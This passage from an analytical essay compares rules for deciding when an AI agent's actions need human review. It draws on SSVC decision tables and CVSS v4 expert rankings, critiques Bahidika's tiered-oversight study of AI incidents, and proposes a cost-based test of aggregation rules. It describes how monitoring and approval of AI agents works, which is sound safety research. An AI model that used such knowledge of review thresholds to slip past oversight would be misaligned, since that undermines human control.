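Tables also quickly get too big. An early SSVC tree had 225 rows for four decisions, so analysts were collecting details that rarely affected the result. Spring and colleagues suggest reconsidering a tree if it has more than about 15 rows per decision, or 60 for four decisions. The 64 agent profiles are just over that limit, and merging the two lowest novelty grades would reduce them to 48. They also suggest shuffling the values of one input at random to see how much the results change, since an input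 that makes no difference can be removed. If consequence is ranked first and the profiles are split into four equal groups, reversibility and novelty would both fail this check.

CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws, has moved from a formula to expert rankings, much as the car industry moved from multiplying ratings to Action Priority. Spring and colleagues complained that nobody had justified the formula in version 3. NIST (2022) then tested whether the formula matched the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS, and concluded that it did, within measured limits.

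Version 4 starts from the experts' judgements. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. Experts compared the groups with one another, and the developers used the Elo algorithm, a method for ranking chess players, to turn the comparisons into a single ranking. Five members of a committee of more than 30 then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the developers averaged their choices. The developers still converted the ranking into scores from 0 to 10.

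That last step may be unnecessary. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* reproduces the severity classes using decision tables instead of scores. One table, which combines three kinds of damage to the affected system, gives the top grade only if the damage to both confidentiality and integrity is high. NIST's high water mark would need only one high rating.

The same approach would be manageable for agents. Experts could skip 936 of the 2,016 pairs of profiles, because one profile in each is at least as bad as the other on every rating. That leaves 1,080 pairs to divide among several experts. The result would reflect those experts' beliefs, though, and they could all be wrong about how often agents make mistakes.

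### What incident records can show

One way to test a rule is to check it against records of real failures rather than opinion. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes four tiers of oversight based on an action's stakes and reversibility. The agent may act freely in the lowest tier, must notify the user in the next, and needs approval in the third. The top tier forbids the action or requires several people to authorise it.

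Bahidika then applied a version of the tiers to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Of its 1,449 incidents, 177 had the necessary classifications. Of those, 121 (68%) fell in the lowest tier, 9 in the second, 6 in the third and 41 (23%) in the top tier.

These figures do not test the combination of stakes and reversibility, because the version applied to the incidents uses autonomy in place of reversibility. The 23% is also just the share of incidents that caused tangible harm, because Bahidika's test puts every such incident in the top tier, whatever the system's autonomy. A person deciding on oversight beforehand would not know whether harm would occur.

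The paper also classifies 15 harmful incidents with low autonomy inconsistently. It includes them in the top tier's 23%, but puts them in the "notify" tier when it later analyses whether the tiers would have prevented the harm. Putting them in "notify" throughout would reduce the top tier to 26 incidents, or 15%.

Three annotators had classified some of the incidents independently, and Bahidika measured how well their classifications agreed on the resulting tier. The measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

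kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The three pairs of annotators had kappas of 0.58, 0.75 and 0.77, though the 0.75 comes from only eight incidents. If the annotators' tiers were distributed like those of all 177 incidents, two annotators would agree by chance about 52% of the time. A kappa of 0.58 would then mean that they agreed on about 80% of incidents, and 0.77 on about 89%. The annotators did not choose the tiers themselves, so these figures measure agreement about what happened in each incident.

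Even a much better study of incidents could not measure over-protection, because a database of failures leaves out the actions that went well. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and two of them cause harm. One rule sends 300 actions to a person, including one of the harmful ones. Another sends 6,000, including both. Judged only on the two incidents, the second rule looks twice as good as the first, and a rule that sent all 10,000 would look as good as the second. Bahidika acknowledges that the pilot does not estimate false positives.

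### A fair test

A proper comparison would start from a log of all an agent's actions, including those that didn't go wrong. Most will probably be harmless actions such as file edits, so researchers should include every action with an unusual profile and only a fraction of the common ones, then weight the results to match the full log.

Several people would then rate each action without knowing how it turned out, which rule anyone favours or what the others said. The SSVC pilot is a useful model. Six analysts assessed nine software flaws from the same written facts, so differences in how they searched for information could not affect the results. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81 on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, but only 0.12 on its impact on safety. On the final decisions it was 0.23 when the analysts acted as software suppliers and 0.30 when they acted as users of the software,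 even though five of the six had helped to write the system. But kappa counts a near miss as a complete disagreement, and the analysts' decisions as suppliers were never more than one step apart. A test of agent ratings should therefore also report the size of the disagreements.

Software would apply every rule to the same ratings, with cut-offs and floors fixed in advance. The researchers would measure the harm some months later, after any undoing, and calculate each rule's total cost:

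total cost = cost of all checks + harm that the checks would have missed.

Suppose each of the two harmful actions in the example costs $5,000, a review costs $2, and reviewers catch half of all errors. The rule that sends 300 actions to review costs $600 in reviews and lets through an average of $7,500 in harm. The rule that sends 6,000 costs $12,000 in reviews and lets through an average of $5,000 in harm. The first rule's total cost is $8,900 lower, even though it doesn't send one of the two harmful actions to review. The researchers would have to measure the catch rate by planting errors at each rule's workload, because reviewers who get 6,000 requests may catch a smaller share of errors.

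The comparison would also be fairer if each rule led to the same number of reviews, since otherwise a rule might do well only because its cut-offs are stricter. Actions that a reviewer blocked are harder to assess because the log doesn't record what harm they would have done. Researchers could replay these actions in an isolated copy of the system, or ask people who haven't seen the ratings to estimate the harm.

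It is not clear that anyone has compared rival aggregation rules on real agent data in this way. Bahidika tested a single rubric. Zhang and colleagues came closer by comparing three rankings, but they used simulated actions.

Such a test could give an organisation a lot of evidence for choosing between the max rule and the sum rule, which assign different oversight levels to 48 of the 64 profiles. It could give much less evidence about the floor, because the sum rule and the mixed rule differ on only three profiles. If one in 10,000 routine deletions is an error, the log would again need about 30,000 routine deletions to be likely to contain one. Few organisations will have that many, so most would have to pool their logs or set the floor by judgement.
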